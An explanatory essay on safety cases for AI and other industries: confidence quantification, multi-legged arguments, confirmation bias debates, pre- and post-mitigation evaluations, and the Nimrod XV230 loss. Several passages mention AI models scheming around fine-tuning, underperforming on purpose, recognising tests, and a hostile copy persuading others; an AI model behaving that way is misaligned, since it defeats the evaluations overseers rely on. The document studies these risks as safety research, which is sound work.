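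More tests of the kind the argument already relies on make almost no difference, even if they lower its own estimate a hundredfold. The developer would do much better to check whether hacking exercises predict attacks, or to have outsiders repeat the analysis. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, and suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that it is real.

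A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all examined papers as closely as the top journals do. Many flawed papers would still escape retraction. The errors can lie in the theory, the model built from it or the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and knew how much was at stake, but they left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

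Similarly, physicists had put the risk of a particle collider destroying the Earth through a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance that the argument contained an error. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument relied on the fact that planets and stars had survived natural collisions, but people could only have observed this from a planet that had itself survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider started running.

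The formula's result depends on the probabilities put into it. The chance of harm if the argument is unsound is particularly hard to estimate, so reviewers have to use judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect this to continue because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in people's knowledge. Rough figures can still show that an estimate is too good to believe. Ord and colleagues apply this to their own reasoning. In their example, someone who gives that reasoning only a 10% chance of being right should still raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

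A flaw could also make the true risk lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a million can be too low by much more than it can be too high. The correction matters less for modest claims. If the developer only has to show that the risk is below one in 1,000, the figure Clymer and colleagues suggested, a total of one in 10,000 is low enough. To get below one in ten million, the developer would need the chance of an unsound argument to be no more than one in 100,000, assuming the same 1% chance of harm if it is unsound. If the chance of an unsound argument were higher than that, more testing within the argument could not make up for it.

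### Two arguments for the same claim

A second argument can reduce the effect of flaws in the first if it does not share them. A later collider study argued that black holes would evaporate, that if they did not they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already show the damage. Each argument covers a case in which the earlier ones fail, whereas an argument that needs ten claims to be true fails if any one of them is false.

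Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. If each of two legs has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%. The gain is much smaller if the legs share an assumption. Suppose the shared assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and the rest of each leg's 10% doubt is independent. The chance that both legs are unsound is then about 5.3%. A third leg that relies on the same assumption could not bring this below 5%, and if the assumption accounts for all the doubt, adding legs that share it does not reduce the chance at all.

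In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) mathematically modelled a more realistic example. One leg was a test in which the software did not fail, and the other was a formal verification that the software matched its specification. In one plausible case, adding the verification leg cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. But a wrong specification could undermine both legs, because the verifiers would prove that the software matched it and the testers might judge the outputs against it.

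Littlewood and Wright also found that a favorable result from a second leg can sometimes lower confidence. For example, if an expert was almost sure that a complicated program contained errors, a verification that found none might suggest that the specification was wrong, which would cast doubt on the testing as well. They do not claim that real experts judging real systems would have this problem.

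An AI developer could combine low scores on dangerous tasks (an inability argument) with evidence that its safeguards stop misuse (a control argument), since the safeguards might work even if the scores were misleading. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through such a case for a company it calls RobotCorp. It finds that many objections that would be fatal to the inability argument alone matter less because the company also relies on control. One serious objection to the control argument remains unresolved: the AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. A developer that combined low scores with good behaviour in tests would gain much less, because a model that recognised tests could undermine both.

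### Attempts to put a number on confidence

Researchers have proposed many ways to express confidence in a safety case as a single figure. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which link claims by conditional probabilities. Six treated a lack of evidence separately from evidence against a claim, and one took a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway found examples in which nine of the techniques gave implausible answers. For the other three, they lacked a suitable worked example to build on.

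In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had eliminated one of them was almost worthless. The overall score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad evidence. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or its evidence, the score dropped to 0.08.

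Another technique rated a list of hazards by asking whether someone independent had checked it and whether the company had records of its staff's training and competence. The list could get a very high rating even if both engineers involved were known to be incompetent, as long as the company had documented their incompetence. When Graydon and Holloway tested a third technique by cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

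These examples show that the techniques can fail, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway's main complaint is that the inventors of the techniques had hardly checked whether they work. The best evidence Graydon and Holloway found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, neither of which showed that the figures were accurate. They rejected the argument that a doubtful number is better than none, because decision-makers may trust a number more than an equally doubtful opinion expressed in words.

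Barrett and colleagues knew of this criticism when they chose Assurance 2.0. Its creators, Bloomfield and Rushby, argue that it avoids the worst problems because assessors check that the argument is logically sound before they calculate anything. But they also say that the figures mean little in absolute terms and are best used for comparisons. Many practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

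The calculation also needs a probability for each claim at the bottom of the argument. Engineers sometimes get these with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the human experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each told to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close enough. On 100 questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus.

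The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack template would prove justified. Its estimates for seven of them, including the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a model down, ranged from 62% to 73%. If these estimates were accurate and the defeaters independent, the chance that none of the eight was justified would be less than one in 3,000. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to deal with most of the defeaters, so this is not an estimate for a finished safety case.

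The panel gave only 19% to the eighth defeater, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning. OpenAI later admitted that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose, which suggests that this was one of the template's more serious weaknesses. The panel's estimates varied little when Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, but copies of one model share its training and are likely to share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different experience.

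Human panels can disagree widely. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes a panel of 12 experts who estimated how often a system would fail. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine still spread over two or three orders of magnitude. Such disagreement is useful to a decision-maker, and a procedure that pushes the panel towards consensus could hide it. In Barrett and colleagues' own forecasting trial, the copies also tended to be wrong more often on the questions where they disagreed most, although the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

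The figures are more useful for deciding what to investigate next. In another example, Barrett and colleagues supposed that resolving a doubt about monitoring would raise confidence in that claim from 60% to 85%, and that resolving one about the emergency procedure would raise confidence in that claim from 80% to 90%. Because the method multiplies the claims together, the monitoring work would increase overall confidence by about 42% and the emergency procedure work by about 13%. A developer with time for only one investigation should probably choose monitoring, unless it would take far more work. The exact percentages could be wrong without changing that choice.

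Published AI safety cases do not yet assess confidence this thoroughly. The RobotCorp example aims for a risk of no more than one in 10,000, but it lists deriving that target and assessing confidence in it as open problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that DeepMind had not analysed how much confidence each of its claims needed. The reviewers recommend asking developers to assess confidence in the main claim or, failing that, to list the parts they consider weakest. Ideally, a reviewer would decide which parts are weakest before seeing the developer's answer.

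## The claim that safety cases bias the search for evidence, and the replies

Confidence in a safety case depends on the evidence people chose to gather. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that people who set out to prove a system safe will choose that evidence badly. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument about AI developers. Defenders of safety cases reply that the problem comes from weak regulators, vague rules or starting too late, not from arguing for safety.

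### Setting out to prove that a system is safe

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, and uses "assurance case" for the broader category of documents. Her objection is therefore to documents whose authors know the conclusion before they start, and it may not apply to everything an industry calls a safety case.

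Leveson gives the reasoning in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, lecture slides from about the same time. She says that people can always find an argument, and some evidence, that a system is safe, whether or not it is. People also tend to notice and interpret evidence in ways that support their goal, which psychologists call confirmation bias. If the goal is to prove safety, they will concentrate on whatever points to safety.

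The claim is mainly that safety cases lead people to search selectively for evidence, although the bias could also affect how they interpret their results. The ladder-hire shop might test a worn ladder, see it bend and blame the floor. To catch that mistake, a second person would have to look at the same bent ladder without knowing what the shop hoped to find.

The best-known experiment on this kind of bias is Peter Wason's *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal, he told them whether the set obeyed the rule. A student who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" every time. But the rule was that the numbers got larger. Only 6 of the 29 announced the right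 rule without first announcing a wrong one. The others could have discovered their mistake by trying a set that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

Wason's students had no financial reason to believe their first guess, so the experiment shows that honest people can collect a run of favourable results and learn very little from them. It does not show how often engineers do this, because engineers have colleagues, standards and lists of known hazards, while the students worked from a single example.

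Telling people to look for counterexamples may not be enough. In *Strategies of Rule Discovery in an Inference Task* (1980), Tweney, Doherty and colleagues told some participants to try to disprove their guesses about a rule for sets of numbers. These participants tested different sets but were no more successful at finding the rule. Participants did much better when asked to find two rules, one covering every set that the other did not. About 60% then got the original rule right on their first attempt. A developer might likewise learn more by asking someone to work out how its model could cause harm than by telling the safety case's author to be sceptical.

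Leveson proposes that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe, rather than that it is safe. In her main example, people who were not advocates of a new missile defence system looked for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing were delayed for six months. In many of their scenarios, every component worked as intended, and the danger came from gaps in the software or obscure timing problems. Leveson says that fault trees and other standard techniques could not have found these scenarios.

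The analysts had a new goal, but they also used a new method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson developed to find accidents that arise from interactions between parts that are working correctly. The example therefore cannot show how many of the scenarios they would have missed if they had used the same method while writing a safety case.

A regulator still has a decision to make if analysts search for dangers instead of evidence of safety. *All we can do is find problems* (2020), an account of a talk by Leveson, records her view that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that there are none. She would rather engineers design safety in from the start than evaluate it afterwards. But if analysts find no dangers, someone has to judge whether they searched well enough, and the reasons for that judgement amount to an argument for safety. Leveson's view is therefore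 a better reason to change how analysts search than to do without safety arguments.

### Asking the same engineers the opposite question

BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system certified for use in cars, tried reversing the goal within a safety case. The company wrote six safety cases for the product between 2010 and 2016, and auditors accepted them all. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that for the 2018 case, the engineers recorded every doubt they could think of about the system's safety and then tried to eliminate each one. They found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others needed changes that would take time, and QNX had to submit 13 formal requests to its certifier explaining how it would make those changes.

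One problem concerned an automatic check for errors in code. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, the company had asked whether they were doing this. The programmers said yes, and an audit of a random sample supported this. In 2018, the company instead asked whether they could think of any occasion when someone had not followed the process. Some explained that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, its author did not always publish new results with the revised version. This had bothered them for some time but had not seemed serious enough to report.

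The engineers also questioned tests in which they deliberately introduced errors into the core of the operating system. They could not rule out that these errors differed from the random ones that occur in real use, so they began making the tests more realistic. An AI developer has the same problem when it uses hacking exercises to predict real attacks.

QNX had no control group, and the account comes from the company itself. Engineers looking at the product for a seventh time might have found new problems whatever question they asked. But the programmers already knew about the missing checks and mentioned them only when the question changed. This suggests that authors who ask for confirmation can miss problems that their own colleagues already know about.

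The result supports Leveson's diagnosis more than her conclusion. QNX kept its safety case and the Goal Structuring Notation it had used for earlier ones, but added a way to record doubts. Hobbs had previously run an experiment on whether the notation itself affects an argument's structure, and later cited it as "some evidence" that the notation encourages confirmation bias, because an analyst who uses it sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. If so, what people use the notation for probably matters more than its symbols. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) starts from the view that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

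### Whether reviewers fall for it

Leveson also doubts that reviewers would catch a biased author's omissions. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) wrote that regulators were moving towards goal-based rules without the techniques to tell whether a company had met the goals. Her concern about confirmation bias was with the review process, and she thought more review would not help if the methods of analysis were inadequate.

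Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, gave several reasons for doubting this, one of which concerns the term itself. Ladkin says that confirmation bias, in its original sense, means that someone believes a thing, acts as if it were true, experiences the world accordingly, and believes it more strongly simply because of that. His example is a vicar who is often late for church and speeds down the hill on a bicycle with poor brakes towards a street where drivers also go too fast. The vicar has never met a car at the wrong moment, which might make him too confident, but that is a different mistake from reading hundreds of pages about a system and deciding to believe them.

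Leveson could give up the term and keep her argument, which is about whether authors leave out unfavourable evidence. Bias towards an accepted safety case can also fit Ladkin's narrower definition. A company that runs a plant for ten years without a disaster may become much surer of its safety case, although ten years is too short a period to reveal much about an accident that it expects once in 10,000 years. Ladkin also concedes that reviewers are biased if they accept a case because it is long and represents a huge amount of work by honest people, though he would call that bias something else.

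Ladkin's more substantial objection is that reviewers see much the same material under either kind of regulation. In civil aviation, which some people say does not use safety cases, reviewers still read arguments with supporting evidence and meet the people who wrote them. Ladkin knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. He works closely with six to twelve professional assessors and has noticed no difference in how they approach the two.

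This is one expert's impression, and most of those assessors worked mainly with safety cases. It also provides little evidence about authors, who decide which tests to run before any reviewer sees the file. In an earlier message on the list, Leveson distinguished a safety case from a final report on work done under prescriptive rules. If the rules specify the tests, the company has less freedom to choose flattering ones. This is an advantage of prescriptive regulation, but only for dangers the regulator already knows about.

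An author who starts out biased can still reach an unwelcome conclusion. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, described one for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, so White expected to argue that it made the train safer. The evidence showed that it increased the overall risk, and that removing or disabling it would be safer. White added that an author could dishonestly ignore unfavourable results under either kind of regulation.

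But an honest person can still search selectively, because someone who never runs the test that would contradict a claim has no contrary evidence to ignore. White had such evidence and took it seriously. White's experience shows that the bias can be resisted, although authors who never discovered their mistake would have no such experience to report.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regulators, whose systems Wilkinson helped develop, put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging safety cases. This answer is reasonable if a regulator has enough staff to do this, but Sujan and colleagues found that regulators often do not. Ladkin would add that regulators also need clear criteria. He describes a standard for reused software that requires "adequate documentation", although most people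 do not know what would be adequate. Assessors then come under pressure to accept weak evidence, and companies cannot understand why their submissions fail.

Reviewers can also change how they form a judgement. In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) worry that a reviewer may trust a case because its author has a good reputation or the system has worked in the past. A reviewer told only to find fault might make the opposite mistake, which they call "negative confirmation bias". They suggest that reviewers consider both whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and whether it is insufficient. For example, a reviewer might give a weight of 0.5 to "sufficient" and 0.2 to "insufficient", and leave 0.3 undecided. Ayoub and colleagues then combine these weights mathematically, which raises the problems that Graydon and Holloway found in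 such methods. A reviewer could skip the calculation and still benefit from considering both possibilities.

### When the company would go ahead anyway

Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, applies the charge to AI developers. He thinks that writing a safety case would put researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He expects this bias to be worse because a company that could not make a good case would very likely release the model anyway. Researchers who found a danger would then have little hope of stopping the release, while the company would still want the document to make it look as good as possible.

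The safety-case frame could lead researchers to search selectively, while the pressure could lead managers to remove bad news that researchers had already found. One could test for selective search by giving similar teams the same model, asking some for a safety case and others for a risk report, and comparing which dangers they investigated. One could test for removal by checking whether findings against the model disappeared from drafts after managers commented. Greenblatt offers neither kind of evidence and presents his argument as a prediction.

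Greenblatt proposes that companies write a risk report that gathers all the significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk. It would cover security incidents and misbehaviour by models, whether the company had kept its commitments, what its employees thought, and where there was too little evidence to rule a risk out. Ideally, outsiders with no financial interest in the company would write it instead, with as much access as employees have. He would not require the report to reach a specific conclusion about the level of risk. He argues that experts disagree so much about AI that readers will get more from the evidence than from the company's verdict.

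Greenblatt admits that companies could also pressure a risk report's authors to play down concerns. He adds in a footnote that staff may stop sharing evidence of risk with one another if outsiders inside the company might publish whatever they learn. A duty to disclose evidence could therefore discourage people from gathering it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism fits the AI version of the safety case. They also criticise that version, because it justifies only a finished model. In their own field, teams are supposed to collect evidence about risks for the safety case throughout development, often with a hazard log, a running list of dangers and what the team is doing about each. An AI developer might record early on that its training data contains information about biological weapons. It could then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards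 because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk.

Starting the safety case early should reduce the pressure, because problems are cheaper to fix at that stage. This addresses bias that builds up as a project nears completion better than bias that comes from the goal itself, since the people writing the case still want to conclude that the system is safe and usually still work for the company. Greenblatt's argument about pressure depends on what the company does if its safety case fails, and an early start would not change that. Feakins and colleagues themselves accept that badly done safety cases can become bureaucratic exercises in confirmation.

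Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, make a similar concession. They regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible, though they reject the assumption that people produce safety cases only at the end of development. They also point out that one could ask of any safety activity whether it works and is worth the cost. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo those of Haddon-Cave, who wanted to remind people that safety cases are about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

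Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, reports that working on safety cases led him to look harder for danger. He realised that an AI system might have a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, one copy of a model might occasionally become hostile to people and persuade all the other copies by repeating the argument that had persuaded it. Clymer concluded that developers may need to use a variety of models that do not share the same faults. He says he would not have been thinking about this if he had not considered how to make a comprehensive safety case.

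Clymer had to ask what would make the whole system safe, and good test results did not answer that. A risk report could include the same danger, but its author could also finish the report without thinking of it. Clymer's experience is evidence against the view that arguing for safety always narrows a person's search. But he is an early advocate of safety cases, and a researcher thinking about them in general is under less pressure than an employee defending a product, so his experience does not show what happens in the weeks before a release. He now thinks that, in the near term, companies should report the risks they observe rather than try to convince everyone that their systems are safe.

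### Stopping at the first good argument

A developer could assess its evidence fairly and still stop gathering it too soon. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, disagree with the view that tests exist only to support a safety case, so that "testing can stop" once one case is compelling. They want developers to test every model both without its safeguards, to see what it could help an attacker do, and with them, to see whether it refuses. Either test might be enough for a safety case, since a developer could argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous or that it reliably refuses to help.

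Their own tests of four models from 2024 show what a developer might miss. They estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, then wrote 39 open-ended questions that resembled dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the open-ended ones and o1 with only 10% to 15%.

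Suppose a model becomes dangerous only when it scores above 80%. OpenAI could then make an inability argument for GPT-4o and release it without testing its refusals. That argument might be sound, but the company would not know that its safeguards failed half the time, and it might rely on the same safeguards for a more knowledgeable successor. Stopping the search for evidence early can therefore do harm even when the safety case is right about the model it covers.

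Bowen and colleagues also found that companies rarely published test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models, but not what it could do without safeguards. Google also let customers fine-tune the model on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but did not report how well the released versions did. OpenAI published both kinds of result for o1.

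Early stopping would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that safety cases caused it. The companies may have run tests they did not publish, or skipped some to save money. The claim would be much stronger if testing regularly declined after developers completed a safety case, but not after they completed another kind of report.

Feakins and colleagues accuse Bowen and colleagues of attacking a straw man. They read the passage as claiming that a 1997 British defence standard lets testing stop once a developer has one good case, and reply that the Ministry of Defence keeps reassessing equipment until it is retired. They are right about the practice, but Bowen and colleagues cite the standard only for its definition of a safety case. The passage describes how someone might use safety cases in AI, not what the military requires.

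A through-life safety case should make early stopping less common, since its authors have to revise it when they learn something new. Authors do not always do this, even in older industries. Feakins and colleagues mention that Kelly complained in 2008 of safety cases becoming "shelf-ware", documents finished and then ignored. A developer could also keep an inability argument up to date for years without ever testing how well the model refuses. The criticism holds for any safety case that covers a single release, and to a lesser degree for a through-life case whose argument needs only one kind of evidence. A rule could fix much of this by requiring tests of both capability and refusal, whatever argument the developer uses.

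### Time that could have gone to testing

MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Clymer values safety cases as a way of thinking but says publishing them is more work than it is worth. He thinks a researcher at an AI company would usually do more good by working on how to align or control models.

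Greenblatt expects that a detailed risk report with outside review would also be expensive and complicated, so diverted effort is a reason to prefer risk reports only if they take less time. The time needed depends partly on how the documents are written. QNX used to prepare two versions of every safety case, one for its auditors and one to convince its own engineers. After it started recording doubts, it needed only one, which Hobbs describes as a significant saving. Counting the hours spent on a safety case would not be enough to show whether it diverts effort from the search for danger, because it also matters what its writers would have done otherwise. A week of writing might set the search back a great deal if the writer is the best tester, but not if the writer is a press officer.

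### Who benefits when the evidence is thin

Greenblatt also gives what may be the best argument against his own proposal, which is that developers should have to show that their models are safe, and asking only for a risk report suggests that they can go ahead without a good reason. Evidence about advanced AI will probably be sparse, and companies will be able to hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. A developer with the burden of proof could not argue for safety from so little evidence, which sounds like a reason to pause. If it only had to report what it knows, the lack of compelling evidence of danger would sound like permission to continue.

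A company that only has to report its findings can avoid a damaging result by not running the test. If it has to prove safety instead, skipping the test doesn't help, as long as the reviewer notices the gap and rejects the case. The burden of proof could then make the company test for things it would rather not know about.

Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear this burden. But he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that complaints about a badly written document would persuade anyone to take strong action. He also thinks that emphasising safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He would still want a developer to say when it can no longer argue convincingly that its models are very safe. The developer might even publish a safety case inside a risk report, along with criticism of it. His disagreement with defenders of safety cases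 is therefore narrower than his title suggests and is mostly about which document should come first.

Whether safety cases bias the search for evidence probably depends on whether anyone can refuse the developer permission to release the model. If a competent reviewer can, missing evidence delays the release, so the developer has a reason to gather it. Greenblatt's argument about pressure is strongest when nobody can, because the developer may then find it easier to argue around missing evidence than to gather it. In that case, a risk report would at least give outsiders the evidence against the model, provided that someone had looked for it.

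## What aviation and nuclear power show about arguments and evidence

According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, poor safety cases came to wide attention after the Royal Air Force (RAF) lost a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft in 2006. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger that destroyed it. Civil aviation and nuclear power face equally serious dangers, but their regulators obtain evidence in other ways. Comparing these industries with the Nimrod example helps to separate the effects of arguing for safety from the effects of who writes the argument and who can reject it.

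### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over southern Afghanistan. Soon afterwards, the crew received fire and smoke warnings at almost the same time. They sent a Mayday call and turned towards Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage they could not reach. Haddon-Cave recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the first fire warning. All 14 people on board died.

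Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the loss for two years at the Defence Secretary's request. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees. The next most likely source of the fuel was a leaking coupling between fuel pipes. The danger had built up in stages as the manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling system supplied by it in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989.

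If the fuel did overflow, no part of the aircraft had failed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* notes that the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed. Engineers had maintained the aircraft correctly, and the crew had flown it correctly. Leveson's method of hazard analysis is meant to find this kind of accident.

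### Who wrote the safety case and who checked it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun the year before. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, a Ministry of Defence group that looked after the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000.

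BAE did notice the hazard that mattered, number H73 on its list, which concerned the cross-feed duct, but it never assessed it properly. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary, which records that BAE left H73 "Open", meaning it still needed work, and "Unclassified", meaning it had no risk rating. BAE left 40% of all hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

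The people who should have caught this did not read the reports properly. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the safety case, and had failed to appoint the independent safety adviser who should have audited it. The team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. George Baber, who led the team, later said the possibility of an explosion in that part of the aircraft should have been rated higher than "improbable". Army Technology reported that a higher rating would have led to further action.

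Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave access to the whole document.

### Mistakes that the crews could have corrected

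Several of the errors were about simple facts. The safety case stated that the compartment where the fire later started had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither. It stated that the cross-feed duct was in use only when the engines were being started, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. It relied on insulation to keep the surface of the ducting cooler, without noting that the insulation had gaps, that some was in poor condition and that some ducting had none.

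They also estimated that leaks from fuel couplings would occur once in a million flying hours. There had been 30 such leaks in 1988 alone, and by 2006 there was about one a fortnight on operational aircraft. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. The RAF also knew from experience that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and re-enter through joints further aft, which is probably what happened to XV230.

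A false statement in a safety case can do more damage than a gap. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the claim about fire suppression could have discouraged people from thinking further about a fire. If the safety case had not mentioned suppression, a reader might have checked whether there was any.

The evidence for all of this was in the leak records and in the everyday knowledge of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod, so finding it did not require advanced analysis. QNX's programmers also knew of lapses that they mentioned only when asked, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case did not ask the aircrew and maintenance staff what they knew.

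### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributed the poor work to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this thought they were documenting something they already knew. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* uses the Review's word "archaeological" to describe the resulting exercise. The people preparing the safety case dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been doing new analysis and looking for gaps.

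A long record without an accident is evidence of safety, but it supports less confidence than people tend to place in it. By the reasoning Littlewood and Strigini applied to software, someone who knows only that a system has gone 30 years without a particular accident should give it an even chance of going another 30 without one. Such a record alone would be a poor basis for calling a catastrophic fire improbable.

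The aircraft also changed over the period the record covers. Flights before 1979 gave no information about the added cooling system, and flights before 1989 gave little about the permanent refuelling equipment. The RAF used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s. The record also included a serious accident in which the crew of one Nimrod ditched in the sea after a punctured fuel tank led to a fire they could not put out.

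In November 2004, part of the hot-air ducting ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still in preparation, so the people writing it could have used this new evidence to reconsider H73. According to Human Factors 101, nobody considered what the incident meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

Work on the safety case began about 30 years too late to influence the design. Kelly calls a case written after the design is final an "apologetic safety case", because an author who faces an expensive redesign may be tempted to explain why a fault does not matter. Feakins and colleagues' advice to begin early cannot help with old equipment. Haddon-Cave agreed with Kelly and his colleague John McDermid that trying to reconstruct the safety case someone should have written for such equipment decades ago does more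 harm than good. They recommended identifying the hazards, checking the controls and looking at how people actually use the equipment.

### The organisation around the document

A better document would not have removed the pressures on the people responsible for it. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes years of reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20% in five years. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased demands on the fleet, and delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept 30-year-old aircraft flying. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that promotion had once depended on looking after airworthiness, but that by 2004 it depended on controlling costs.

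Baber told the Review that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior oversight above him. Haddon-Cave concluded that Baber and a colleague had been so preoccupied with cuts and reorganisation that they gave the safety case much less attention than it needed. He thought this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them.

Replacing the safety case with a risk report might not have helped, because people can also ignore a good risk report. In 1998, an independent team reviewed the Nimrod fleet and warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and rising demands. The team did not have to argue that the aircraft was safe, so its report was closer to the risk report that Greenblatt recommends. The warnings were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus" in the notes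 of a meeting held to discuss the report. Haddon-Cave judged the warnings very prescient.

### How argument displaced evidence, and where it did not

Only some of the failures in the Nimrod's safety case are examples of safety arguments displacing evidence, though the case is often cited as proof that they do.

| What went wrong | Where the fault lay | Form of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Authors collected old papers that suggested safety and did not consult crews | Document | Selective search |
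| Authors described fire protection that did not exist | Document | None necessarily; nobody checked a basic fact |
| The project team and QinetiQ signed off BAE's work with 40% of hazards open | Organisation | Early stopping |
| BAE did not disclose how many hazards remained open | Organisation | None; it concealed a known gap |
| Managers neglected the case while making cuts | Organisation | None; other work displaced the case |

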